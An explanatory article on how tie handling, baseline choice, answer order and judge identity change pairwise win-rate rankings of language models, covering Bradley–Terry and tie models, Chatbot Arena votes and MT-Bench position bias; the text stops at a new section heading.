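# How tie handling, baseline choice and judge identity change pairwise win-rate rankings

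## How pairwise verdicts become a ranking

A language model's pairwise win rate is the share of comparisons with other models that it wins. In each comparison, two models answer the same prompt and a third model picks the better answer. Developers use win rates for tasks that have no answer key, such as drafting an email, explaining a tax rule or writing a story. People can judge the answers too, but they are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, argued for using a strong model in their place. On their set of 80 two-turn questions, GPT-4's verdicts matched those of human experts 85% of the time, excluding ties, while the experts matched one another 81% of the time. Public leaderboards such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard also use model judges, and many papers on training methods report their gains as win rates.

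The system is the model under test. The judge is the model that compares the answers, and a verdict is its output on one comparison. Most leaderboards compare every system's answers with those of one fixed model, the baseline.

Turning pairwise verdicts into a ranking takes about half a dozen decisions, which are easy to miss because benchmark software makes them by default. Most benchmarks hardcode one closed judge and support one protocol, according to *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for running the main benchmarks with interchangeable judges. Benchmarks can also differ in several of these choices at once. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) notes that AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard differ in the judge, the judge's prompt, the verdict format and the set of questions. If the two leaderboards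 order some systems differently, nobody can tell from the leaderboards alone which of these differences is responsible.

### One prompt, two answers

One question used by Zheng and colleagues was about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot, each replied with a bulleted list. One list included dress code and learning a few Japanese phrases, while the other had more on hierarchy and forms of address. GPT-4, the judge, had instructions to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard the answers' length and order. It had to give a short explanation followed by a letter: A for the first answer, B for the second, or C for a tie.

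GPT-4 preferred whichever list came first, despite an instruction to ignore order. It called that list more detailed in both runs, citing dress code and language in one and titles and eye contact in the other.

Suppose GPT-3.5 is the baseline and Vicuna is the system under test. With this judge and this baseline, the order of the answers alone decides whether Vicuna gets a win or a loss. A different judge might have picked the same list in both orders, and a different baseline might have written a list that loses to Vicuna's outright, so the choice of judge and baseline matters even before any verdicts are counted.

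Some benchmarks randomise the order and rely on flips like this one cancelling out over hundreds of prompts. Others judge every pair twice, once in each order, and average the two results, which gives Vicuna half a point. Zheng and colleagues preferred a stricter rule, under which a system wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts count as a tie. This also gives Vicuna half a point. The two rules differ when one order produces a win and the other a tie, in which case averaging gives 0.75 and the strict rule gives 0.5.

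Some judges give their verdict on a five-step scale from clear loss to clear win instead of as a single letter. The default judge of Lushtaku and colleagues gives each answer a mark from 0 to 10, and a formula converts the difference in marks into a number between 0 and 1. Marks of 10 and 1 give 0.94, while marks of 10 and 9 give 0.57. A system that beat the baseline by one mark on every prompt would therefore score 57% in this format and 100% with single-letter verdicts.

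### From verdicts to a win rate

The usual scoring gives 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Against a fixed baseline, the win rate is the average over all N prompts:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / N

If Vicuna won 300 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, tied 145 and lost 360, its win rate would be 46.3% with each tie counted as half a win, 45.5% with ties dropped and 37.3% with ties counted as losses. Many judges also favour long answers, so a leaderboard may then use a regression to estimate what the system's win rate would have been if both answers were equally long.

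Sorting the systems by their win rates against the baseline ranks every system except the baseline itself. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives the baseline a score of 1 minus the average win rate of the other systems. This can rank the baseline below systems it beats. If three systems have win rates of 90%, 45% and 45%, the baseline beats two of them but scores 40% and ranks last.

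### Rankings with many opponents

Some rankings have no baseline. On Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, each model meets many opponents, some far more often than others. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who built the site, explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they showed voters more pairs of similar strength because those pairs need the most votes to settle. Raw win rates would be misleading on such data, since a strong model that mostly meets other strong models can win less often than a middling one with easy opponents.

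The standard remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952. It gives each system i a strength θᵢ and derives the chance of a win from the difference between two strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Two systems of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 0.2 gives the stronger system a 55% chance, a gap of 1 gives it 73% and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. To fit the model, a program finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Only the differences between strengths affect these probabilities, so analysts set one system's strength to an arbitrary value. Many leaderboards then multiply the strengths by about 174 to get numbers that look like chess ratings. On that scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning.

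When the basic model is fitted, a system that never loses would get an infinite strength. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, avoid this by adding half an imaginary win in each direction for every pair. The basic model also does not account for ties, as Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. The common fix is to count each tie as half a win for each system, though some extended models give ties their own probability.

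Sorting by win rate or by Bradley–Terry strength often gives the same ranking. When systems are compared only against a single baseline, a system's fitted strength rises with its win rate, so the systems come out in the same order. The baseline's own place can still differ, and in the example above Bradley–Terry would put it second. The two orders also agree in a round robin, where every system meets every other, as long as all pairs meet equally often. Bradley–Terry is useful mainly when the schedule is uneven, as it is on Chatbot Arena.

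Another choice is how to rank models whose strengths are too close to separate. Chiang and colleagues put an interval around each model's strength. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share a rank.

### What a fixed baseline saves

With M systems and N prompts, a baseline design needs about M × N judgments. A round robin needs N × M(M − 1)/2, because it compares every pair of systems on every prompt. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran both designs with 22 systems and 750 prompts. One baseline took 16,500 judgments per judge and the round robin took 173,250, ten and a half times as many. The ratio rises to 22 when a leaderboard adds a twenty-third system, which would need 750 new judgments against the baseline or 16,500 against all the other systems. Judging in both orders doubles all these judgment counts. Salinas and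 colleagues put the cost of evaluating one model on AlpacaEval at about $24.

An outside baseline saves no comparisons in small studies. With three systems, comparing every pair takes three comparisons per prompt, the same number as comparing each system with the baseline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore recommend comparing so few systems directly with each other.

In the baseline design, the systems being ranked are never compared directly with each other. System A is judged better than system B because A did better against a third model, the baseline. This inference requires the judge's preferences to be transitive, and it requires a baseline against which A and B get different results. A prompt on which both lose to the baseline doesn't help distinguish them.

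### Counting reversed pairs

Most studies of how far a ranking moves report Kendall's τ. It takes every pair of systems and compares their order in two rankings; τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, exactly reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings come out near 0. If neither ranking has ties, the two shares add up to 1, which gives a simple conversion:

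share of reversed pairs = (1 − τ) / 2

Nine systems form 36 pairs, so a τ of 0.889 means two pairs are reversed, 0.667 means six, and 0.167 means fifteen. Han and Kim convert τ the same way for their own nine systems, where a drop from 0.889 to 0.667 means four more reversed pairs.

Counting reversed pairs is useful because the same τ can correspond to different numbers of reversals, depending on how many systems a study ranks. A τ of 0.667 means one swap of neighbours among four systems, but about 38 reversals among 22 systems, which form 231 pairs. One reversed pair lowers τ by 0.056 with nine systems and by only 0.009 with 22, so a drop of 0.05 is roughly one reversal with nine systems and six with 22.

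Readers also cannot tell from τ where in the ranking the reversals occur. Six reversed pairs among nine systems could mean that the top system dropped to seventh place while the others kept their order, or that several neighbouring systems traded places. The first case is alarming for anyone who cares about the winner, but the second may not matter to them.

Some studies report Spearman's ρ instead of τ. Spearman's ρ correlates the rank numbers and does not convert into a count of pairs. The two measures are not interchangeable. In Han and Kim's data, a τ of 0.889 goes with a ρ of 0.967, and a τ of 0.667 with a ρ of 0.783.

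### Scores, orders and single pairs

A new tie rule or a new judge can change every score on a leaderboard without changing the ranking. Adding three points to every system's win rate, for example, leaves the order the same, as does any other distortion that keeps higher scores above lower ones. Lushtaku and colleagues warn that their scores are not comparable with the published leaderboards because they replaced each benchmark's verdict format, but that alone is no reason to distrust their rankings. An equal shift can still change whether a system beats the baseline, for example by raising its win rate from 49% to 52%.

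Conversely, a ranking can barely change while the one comparison of interest reverses. A paper that proposes a training method usually depends on a single comparison, between the new method and the old. Among 22 systems, a τ of 0.99 allows about one reversed pair, which could be that one. Han and Kim therefore assess the conclusion about a pair separately, checking whether the head-to-head win rate is above or below 50% and whether it is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%.

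Under the Bradley–Terry model, verdicts between two systems of similar strength are almost random, while verdicts between systems far apart in strength are lopsided and keep the ranking stable. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, simulated judges that all agreed with human choices exactly 60% of the time but erred on different pairs. The judges whose errors fell on distant pairs recovered the true ranking much less well. A judge's rate of agreement with people therefore doesn't determine how accurate its ranking will be. The paper's tests with real judges used school texts and student essays, not chatbot answers, but the argument comes from the mathematics of the model and should carry over. The finding helps less when comparing the best current systems, since those are mostly close pairs, and Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs matter more in that setting.

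Win rates have sampling error even when the judge is perfectly consistent, because the prompts are only a sample of what people might ask. When a win rate is near 50% and there are few ties, its standard error is √(0.25/N), where N is the number of prompts. For AlpacaEval's 805 prompts that is about 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends 3.5 points either way. Lushtaku and colleagues found similar intervals by resampling. For example, one system that scored 54% on AlpacaEval had an interval from 51% to 58%. The standard error is 2.2 points with 500 prompts and 5.6 points with MT-Bench's 80 questions.

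Comparing two systems through a baseline combines the errors of both scores. If the errors were independent, the difference between the scores would have a standard error of 2.5 points on 805 prompts. It is usually smaller, since systems tend to do well and badly on the same prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated that detecting a small edge, where one system does better on 55% of the prompts on which the two get different verdicts, takes 617 such prompts.

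The 1.8-point figure is a useful yardstick. If a change of tie rule moves a score by one point, a new set of prompts could easily have moved it as far. But adding prompts reduces sampling error without removing a scoring rule's bias toward a certain kind of system.

### What human votes can check

Researchers usually check a judge's ranking against a human ranking, most often the one from Chatbot Arena. A visitor to the site types any prompt, reads two anonymous answers, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Only then does the site reveal the models' names. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. Its builders expected most of those users to be hobbyists and researchers, so the votes reflect the tastes of a particular group.

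A high τ against this ranking means that the judge orders systems roughly as those voters do. For a company that wants people to like its chatbot, that may be enough. The votes are a weaker guide to whether the preferred answers are correct. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to relabel 160 battles, checking facts with a search engine. Each of these experts agreed with the original voters on 73% to 83% of the battles, while the experts agreed with one another on 79% in one set of battles and 90% in the other. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The voters still favored the stronger model, with GPT-4-Turbo beating the much weaker Llama-2-13B in 81% of battles by their votes and 87% to 89% by the experts' labels.

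The gap between what voters prefer and what is correct is easier to measure on questions with a definite answer. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) examined arena votes on such questions, using two models to label the answers and keeping only the cases where both models agreed. When only one of the two answers was correct, voters chose it 74% of the time. They made mistakes on problems with complex formulas or exact calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. *Search Arena* (2025), which collected votes on models that search the web, found that experts agreed with users on 68% of 100 sampled votes, excluding ties, where guessing would give 50%. Its researchers decline to treat the preferred answer as the correct one.

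Careless reading probably explains part of this. *compar:IA* (2026), on the French government's arena, acknowledges that some users may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which analyzes votes from the same arena, states that arena rankings measure preference and do not directly measure factual accuracy or technical capability. Averaging over many votes removes the random part of such errors, but not a bias that most voters share, such as a preference for bold headings.

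Judges have the same weakness, which limits what agreement between judges and voters can prove. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, a customer's books cost $280 in total, but one answer gave $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 judged $295 correct and wrote out a sum that supposedly came to that figure, although it reached $280 when it solved the problem on its own. A voter in a hurry might well have picked $295 too. Han and Kim conclude from their own comparison of judges that a judge whose verdicts are closer to the voters' has similar preferences to theirs, but is not necessarily right more often.

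Two problems limit how much we can infer from a judge's correlation with the human ranking. First, the people and the judge have often seen different prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had no access to the underlying votes and used the published Arena scores, so their judges read benchmark questions while the voters had asked their own. Some of the disagreement may come from that mismatch. Han and Kim avoided this problem by giving their judges the same battles that people had voted on, although each battle then has only one person's vote. Second, the correlation is noisy. With 6,500 judgments per judge, Salinas and colleagues could distinguish a 72-billion-parameter judge from a 32-billion-parameter one by how often each agreed with individual human votes (50% against 48%, each ±0.6 points). Their correlations with the human ranking were 0.88 and 0.90, with standard deviations of 0.07 and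 0.05, so the difference is too small relative to the noise to favor either judge.

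## Tie scoring: Chatbot Arena votes under different rules

In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of Chatbot Arena votes and found that roughly 30% to 40% of each set were draws. A leaderboard has to either score draws or discard them, and that choice can change which system ranks higher.

The usual way to score a tie, the half-win rule, gives each side half a point. Another option is to drop ties and average over the remaining comparisons. *Model Rankings*, a live leaderboard from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS), shows head-to-head win rates calculated this way. A stricter option counts only outright wins, so a tie scores the same as a loss. For a system with W wins, L losses and T ties over N prompts, the half-win score is (W + T/2) / N, the score without ties is W / (W + L) and the share of outright wins is W /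 N.

### One example under three rules

Suppose systems A and B each face the same baseline on the same 100 prompts. A wins 40, loses 10 and ties 50. B wins 58, loses 30 and ties 12.

| Rule | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-win rule | 65.0% | 64.0% | A |
| Ties dropped | 80.0% | 65.9% | A |
| Outright wins | 40.0% | 58.0% | B |

A often ties with the baseline and seldom loses to it, while B wins more often but also loses three times as often. The half-win rule puts A only slightly ahead, because with a fixed number of prompts the score depends only on wins minus losses, which is 30 for A and 28 for B. If a tie were worth t points, A would score 40 + 50t and B 58 + 12t, so A leads only when t is above 0.47.

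A's one-point lead under the half-win rule is well within sampling error, since the difference has a standard error of about 5.5 points if the errors in the two scores are independent. The other two rules conflict more seriously. B leads by 18 points on outright wins (standard error about 7), and A leads by 14 points with ties dropped (standard error about 7.6). With 1,000 prompts in the same proportions, B would still lead on outright wins and A with ties dropped, each by more than five standard errors.

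More data can't resolve the differences between the tie rules, because they measure different things. The share of outright wins measures how often a system improves on the baseline, while the score without ties measures how often it is better when the judge sees a difference.

### Ties as a third outcome

*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes the half-win rule as a common heuristic and favours models that give ties their own probability. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces such models to Glenn and David, who in 1960 extended an earlier model of paired comparisons by adding a threshold for noticing a difference. Rao and Kupper did the same for the Bradley–Terry model in 1967, and Davidson published a different extension in 1970.

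Both extensions are easiest to write with strengths on a multiplicative scale, πᵢ = e^θᵢ, where θᵢ is the strength used so far. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which includes both among its ranking methods, gives the Rao–Kupper model as:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + κπⱼ)

P(tie) = (κ² − 1)πᵢπⱼ / ((πᵢ + κπⱼ)(κπᵢ + πⱼ))

The parameter κ is at least 1 and sets how large a difference must be before the judge notices it. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that Rao and Kupper had in mind judges whose "sense of perception is not sharp enough" to detect small differences. On the θ scale, the model shifts the Bradley–Terry curve by ln κ, so a system needs a lead of ln κ to have an even chance of an outright win. There are no ties when κ is 1, and two equally strong systems tie a third of the time when κ is 2.

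Davidson's model is:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

P(tie) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

Here ν sets how common ties are. Two equal systems tie with probability ν/(2 + ν), which is zero when ν is 0 and a third when ν is 1. Davidson started from the psychologist Duncan Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of a win against a loss should equal the ratio of the two strengths. His model satisfies this for every ν, unlike the Rao–Kupper model.

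Davidson's model and Rao and Kupper's model give different probabilities even when both are set to give equally strong systems a one-third chance of a tie. If one system is four times as strong as the other, Davidson's model gives the stronger system a 57% chance of winning, a 14% chance of losing and a 29% chance of a tie. Rao and Kupper's model gives 67%, 11% and 22%. The odds of a win against a loss are 4 to 1 in Davidson's model and 6 to 1 in Rao and Kupper's.

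### Tie models with a single baseline

A proper model of ties does not settle how to rank A and B when every system faces only the baseline, because each model then reduces to a simple count, and the two counts give different results.

Set the baseline's strength to 1 and let every system share the same ν. In Davidson's model, the part of the log-likelihood that involves a system's strength π is:

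(W + T/2) ln π − N ln(π + 1 + ν√π)

In Davidson's model, a tie counts half as much as a win because its probability contains √π, or π to the power of one half. Wins and ties therefore affect the estimate only through W + T/2. At the best fit, the predicted half-win score equals the observed one, and the predicted score rises with π. The model therefore ranks the systems in the same order as the half-win rule, with A ahead.

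In the Rao–Kupper model, the tie probability is (κ² − 1) times the probability of a win times the probability of a loss. Each tie therefore enters the likelihood as one full win and one full loss:

(W + T) ln P(win) + (L + T) ln P(loss)

plus a term that does not depend on π. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

(W + T) / (L + T) = π(π + κ) / (κπ + 1)

The right-hand side rises with π for every allowed κ, so if all systems share one κ, the model ranks them by (W + T)/(L + T). This ratio is 90/60 = 1.50 for A and 70/42 ≈ 1.67 for B, so B ranks above A.

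The two models disagree because, when wins minus losses stay the same, extra ties pull a system toward the baseline under the Rao–Kupper model but make no difference under Davidson's model or the half-win rule. The pull makes sense if a tie is evidence that the system and the baseline are close. Dropping ties pushes the system away from the baseline, since the same net wins now come from fewer comparisons.

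An analyst can get the Rao–Kupper order by accident, without using a tie model. If a program fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry model but enters each tie as a full win and a full loss, instead of half a win and half a loss, A has 90 wins in 150 results (60%) and B has 70 in 112 (62.5%), so B leads. This mistake is realistic, since Tang and colleagues describe an early Arena method that updated ratings vote by vote and applied both a win and a loss for every draw. If both updates start from the same ratings, their sum is twice the update from a half-win.

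### Opponents of unequal strength

These shortcuts depend on the schedule. In a round robin where all pairs meet equally often, Davidson's model still ranks systems by their half-win scores. Once there are several opponents, the Rao–Kupper model can no longer be reduced to a simple count, because the weight of each result then depends on how surprising it was.

When systems face different opponents, a model has to adjust their scores for opponent strength, and Bradley–Terry and Davidson adjust by different amounts. Suppose system X scores 95% against system Y, counting ties as half-wins. System C meets only X and scores 10%, while system D meets only Y and scores 69%. Bradley–Terry with half-wins estimates that C would score 67.9% against Y, which puts C below D. Davidson's model with ν = 1 estimates 70.3%, which puts C above D. The estimates differ by only 2.4 points even with such lopsided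 matches, so the choice of model should mostly affect systems ranked close together.

Dropping ties can make an even schedule uneven. If two systems give similar answers and tie on most prompts, few of their comparisons remain, and the fitted ranking depends more on how each did against the other systems.

Arena deliberately shows some pairs of models more often than others. To correct for this, Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the probability of showing that pair. The *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) from LMArena, as the site's operator was then called, records an improved version of this weighting in July 2025. If every pair had been compared, ideal weights would make the half-win and Davidson rankings agree again. But weighting cannot supply votes for pairs that were never compared, such as a retired model and one released after it.

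Neither tie model helps if preferences are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Both models place every system on a single scale, and *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* warns that forcing circular preferences onto one scale can distort the ranking.

### Refitting the Arena votes

So far κ and ν have been the same for every pair, which fits the example badly. With one shared ν, Davidson's model predicts about 31 ties each for A and B, but the actual counts are 50 and 12.

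Ameli and colleagues found the same problem in real votes. More than a third of their Chatbot Arena data consisted of ties, and the standard tie models had prediction errors of 10% to 20%. They therefore let the threshold differ from pair to pair. They built the thresholds from a small number of factors for each model, because 150 models form 11,175 pairs and estimating each threshold separately would take far too many parameters. In the simplest version, each model has one number, and a pair's threshold is the sum of its two models' numbers. This improved the fit substantially.

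Letting the tie parameter differ between systems can also change the ranking. If A and B each get their own ν, Davidson's model can match all their results exactly, and a system's strength becomes W/L. That gives A 4.0 and B 1.9, the same order as dropping ties. If each gets its own κ, the Rao–Kupper strengths are 2.4 for A and 1.8 for B. B's lead under the Rao–Kupper model therefore came from assuming that ties are equally easy for both systems to get.

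The better fit is good evidence that some pairs of chatbots tie more often than their strengths would suggest. It does not show that the new ranking is more accurate, because a statistical model can predict ties better without predicting winners any better. When every pair has its own tie parameter, Davidson's model estimates the gap between two chatbots only from their wins and losses. An analyst who uses it this way is in effect assuming that ties are weak evidence about strength.

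### Arena's scoring of ties and "both are bad"

Arena's "tie" and "both are bad" votes mean different things, but the early ranking code apparently treated them alike. A reply in the Hugging Face discussion *Human level representation?* quotes Elo code that gave each model 0.5 for either vote. Arena used Elo, the chess rating system, before it moved to Bradley–Terry. Chiang and colleagues mainly discuss votes with a winner, though they note that their method also works for outcomes between 0 and 1.

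Arena still uses the Bradley–Terry model, according to its *FAQ*. The company has published its ranking code, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the post that introduced the code, describes the basic model and an extension for features such as style, but no separate model of ties. Neither page gives the score for a tied vote, nor does Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. In that policy, Arena promises that its changelog lists all changes of method since July 2025, and the entries up to December 2025 include no change to tied votes. The most likely current rule is therefore half a point for both kinds of tied vote.

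Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database of 128,287 comparisons among 53 models, instead codes a tie as 0.5 but "both are bad" as 0, the same as a loss. Averaging these codes would lower both models' scores whenever a voter rejected them together. A model that happened to receive difficult prompts would then score worse even if it did no worse than its opponents on them.

The difference matters because "both are bad" votes are common and their share has changed. AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026) summarises a talk in which Arena's Peter Gostev examined battles between the top 25 models. Before reasoning models, 17% to 20% of votes rejected both answers. The share fell to about 12% after OpenAI released o1 and to about 9% in the latest period he covered. In mathematics, it started at around 25% to 27% and then fell sharply. Among difficult software prompts from experts,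 it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. Gostev cautions that users' prompts and expectations also changed over those years.

Scoring a rejection of both answers as half a win for each model is defensible if the only aim is to rank the models, since the vote favours neither. But it hides how often people reject a model's answers, and a model could lead the ranking while giving many such answers. One of Gostev's examples is a request for a joke, where one answer may be less bad than the other without being worth using.

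Arena also uses "tie" for models that its data cannot separate. The leaderboard gives each model a unique rank and a range from the best to the worst rank that the uncertainty in the scores allows. Arena calls two models tied if these ranges overlap, even if no voter called a battle between them a draw.

### What a draw says about two models

The half-win rule pulls two ratings together after a draw, which makes sense if a draw means the models are about equally good. Tang and colleagues tested that assumption by ignoring draws when updating ratings and checking whether the ratings predicted later votes better. They used 106,000 battles between text models, 24,000 between models that search the web and 30,000 between models that read images. They tried four rating systems: Elo, Glicko-2 (a later chess system), a version of Bradley–Terry that updates after every vote, and TrueSkill (which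 Microsoft designed to match players on Xbox Live).

The program took the battles in chronological order and predicted a win, a loss or a draw from the current ratings before updating them. It predicted a draw when the two models' chances of winning differed by less than a set margin. The researchers tuned this margin on the first 5% of each dataset with draw updates switched on, so the tuning did not favour their hypothesis. The test still included draws as outcomes to predict, even when draws did not update the ratings.

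Ignoring draws raised accuracy by an average of 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. Removing the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so using less data does not explain the gain. Ratings that ignored draws were also better at predicting draws, at every margin tested.

These relative gains are small in absolute terms. For Bradley–Terry, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3% on the search data and from 47.0% to 47.5% on the image data. The gains are more impressive for their consistency than their size, and they suggest that Arena's draws carry little information about which model is stronger. However, they do not show how many models would change rank.

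Tang and colleagues then looked for a better explanation of draws. They had GPT-4.1 score the prompts of 3,000 battles for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. Voters were more likely to pick a winner on the most subjective prompts, and the other scores made no significant difference. Across all 106,000 text battles, the gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered. Draws were less common only in the tenth of battles with the largest gaps, by 4% to 11%.

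That last result is weaker evidence against the equality view than it looks. With ν at 1, Davidson's model predicts ties in 33% of battles between equals, 31% when one model leads by 100 Arena points, and 26% when it leads by 200. Davidson's model therefore also predicts a nearly flat curve across small gaps. The small drop among the largest gaps is more of a problem for it, though how much depends on how large those gaps were.

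The easy-prompt explanation also has a gap, because the analysis treats all draws as one category. Voters have good reason to call a draw when two models both answer an easy question correctly, but "both are bad" votes should be more common on hard prompts. Pooling the two could hide a real effect of difficulty on the hardest prompts. Separating them would be simple and worthwhile.

Some draws may be closer to missing data than to judgments that the answers are equal, because Chiang and colleagues offered the two extra buttons to voters who were unsure. Arena now tells visitors that there is no pressure to vote if they cannot decide. The results of Tang and colleagues show that draws cluster on easy, objective prompts, so dropping them gives subjective prompts more weight in the ranking. If draws fell at random, dropping them would only reduce precision.

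Each Arena battle has its own prompt, so there is a good case for attributing many draws to the prompt. Otherwise, a model that happens to receive easy questions would drift toward its opponents' ratings. This argument does not apply to a benchmark with fixed prompts and a fixed baseline. A and B answered the same 100 prompts, so easy prompts cannot explain why A tied 50 times and B only 12. The difference must come from the systems and how the judge compares them with the baseline. For instance, A may be a lightly retrained copy of the baseline that often gives nearly the same answer.

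Dropping A's ties would then discard half of the evidence about A, including most of the evidence that it resembles the baseline. The half-win rule is the safer default here, as long as the tie rate is reported with the score. Model judges also produce ties for reasons unrelated to equal quality, such as contradictory verdicts in the two answer orders, the wording of the judge's instructions, or a rule that declares a tie when the winning answer is much longer. The full counts are more useful than any single score to someone deciding whether to replace the baseline. A would improve 40 answers and worsen 10, while B would improve 58 and worsen 30, so the better choice depends on how much harm a worse answer does.

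## Answer order: MT-Bench and the ties that double judging produces

A judge has position bias if the order of the answers affects its verdict. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues had the judge compare each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. Many of the ties in their results were therefore recorded because the judge's two verdicts contradicted each other, not because the judge declared a tie.

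To measure the bias on pairs that were hard to tell apart, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice and showed the two answers to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 was consistent on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, on 24%. The inconsistent verdicts mostly favoured the answer shown first. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first on 75% of the pairs, and GPT-4 did so on 30%. Judges are more consistent when one answer is clearly better, so these rates overstate the problem for systems far apart in quality. They matter more for close rivals, which are also the most likely to swap places in a ranking.

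GPT-4's 85% agreement with human experts excludes ties and contradictory verdicts. When these are included, its agreement with experts on the first turn is 66%, and the experts' agreement with one another falls from 81% to 63%. Both drops are partly due to the additional outcome, since random guessing would agree 50% of the time with two outcomes but 33% with three.

Order can also decide which of two systems comes out ahead, as Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023). They compared Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT on 80 questions. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the questions when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. With GPT-4 as the judge, the effect was reversed, and Vicuna won 51.3% when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. Against Alpaca-13B, a weaker model, Vicuna won 92.5% in both orders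 with GPT-4 as the judge.

### Random order, averaging and the tie rule

Random order is the remedy that needs the fewest judgments, at one per prompt. Averaging the scores from both orders takes two, as does MT-Bench's stricter tie rule.

If the judge must name a winner every time, averaging and the tie rule give identical scores. Random order gives the same score on average, but with more noise. If the judge contradicts itself on 35% of pairs, as GPT-4 did in the MT-Bench test, the random choice of order alone gives the win rate a standard error of 3.3 points over 80 prompts and 1.0 point over 805.

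Double judging removes that noise but requires twice as many judgments. When the win rate is near 50%, using the same number of judgments on twice as many prompts, each judged once in random order, gives a more precise score unless the judge contradicts itself on more than half of the pairs. The better reason to judge twice is to measure how often the judge contradicts itself.

Averaging and the tie rule diverge once verdicts carry strengths or probabilities. Suppose a judge gives the probability that system X's answer is better than the baseline's:

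| Prompt | X shown first | X shown second | Averaging | Tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.675 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Win rate | | | 62.5% | 50.0% |

A second system, Y, scores 0.65 and 0.55 in the two answer orders on each of the first two prompts, 0.55 and 0.35 on the third, and 0.20 and 0.10 on the fourth. Y gets 45% under averaging and 62.5% under the tie rule, so averaging ranks X above Y and the tie rule ranks Y above X. Averaging favours X because the judge strongly prefers it in one order and only mildly prefers its opponent in the other. The tie rule doesn't account for that difference and gives Y full credit for two narrow but consistent wins.

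Some evidence suggests that the strength of the judge's preferences is worth keeping. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared two procedures on answer pairs with a known better answer, counting a tie as half a point. The first combined the judge's verdicts from the two orders, while the second averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders before picking a winner. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the second procedure raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench, a collection of such pairs, and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench. The procedures can differ only where the two orders disagree, so the whole gain comes from pairs that the first procedure does not decide.

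The gain depends heavily on the judge. For GPT-4o, a similar comparison on RewardBench showed a gain of less than one point. Picking a winner for every doubtful pair also made Llama's predictions overconfident. Wang and colleagues avoided this by keeping the averaged probability as a fractional score.

Averaging doesn't remove every effect of position bias. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add an order term to the Bradley–Terry model:

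P(judge prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ + ab)))

Here a is 1 if i's answer comes first and −1 if it comes second, and b is the judge's position effect. If i is stronger by 1 and b is 2, the judge prefers i's answer 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% of the time when it comes second. The average is 61%, but a judge with the same preferences and no position bias would prefer i's answer 73% of the time.

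Position bias therefore pulls averaged win rates toward 50%. If b is the same for every pair, the same formula adjusts every system's win rate, so their order against a single baseline doesn't change. But scores from different judges become hard to compare. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about the tie rule, because the more often a judge contradicts itself, the more half points it gives every system.

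### When the judge can answer "equal"

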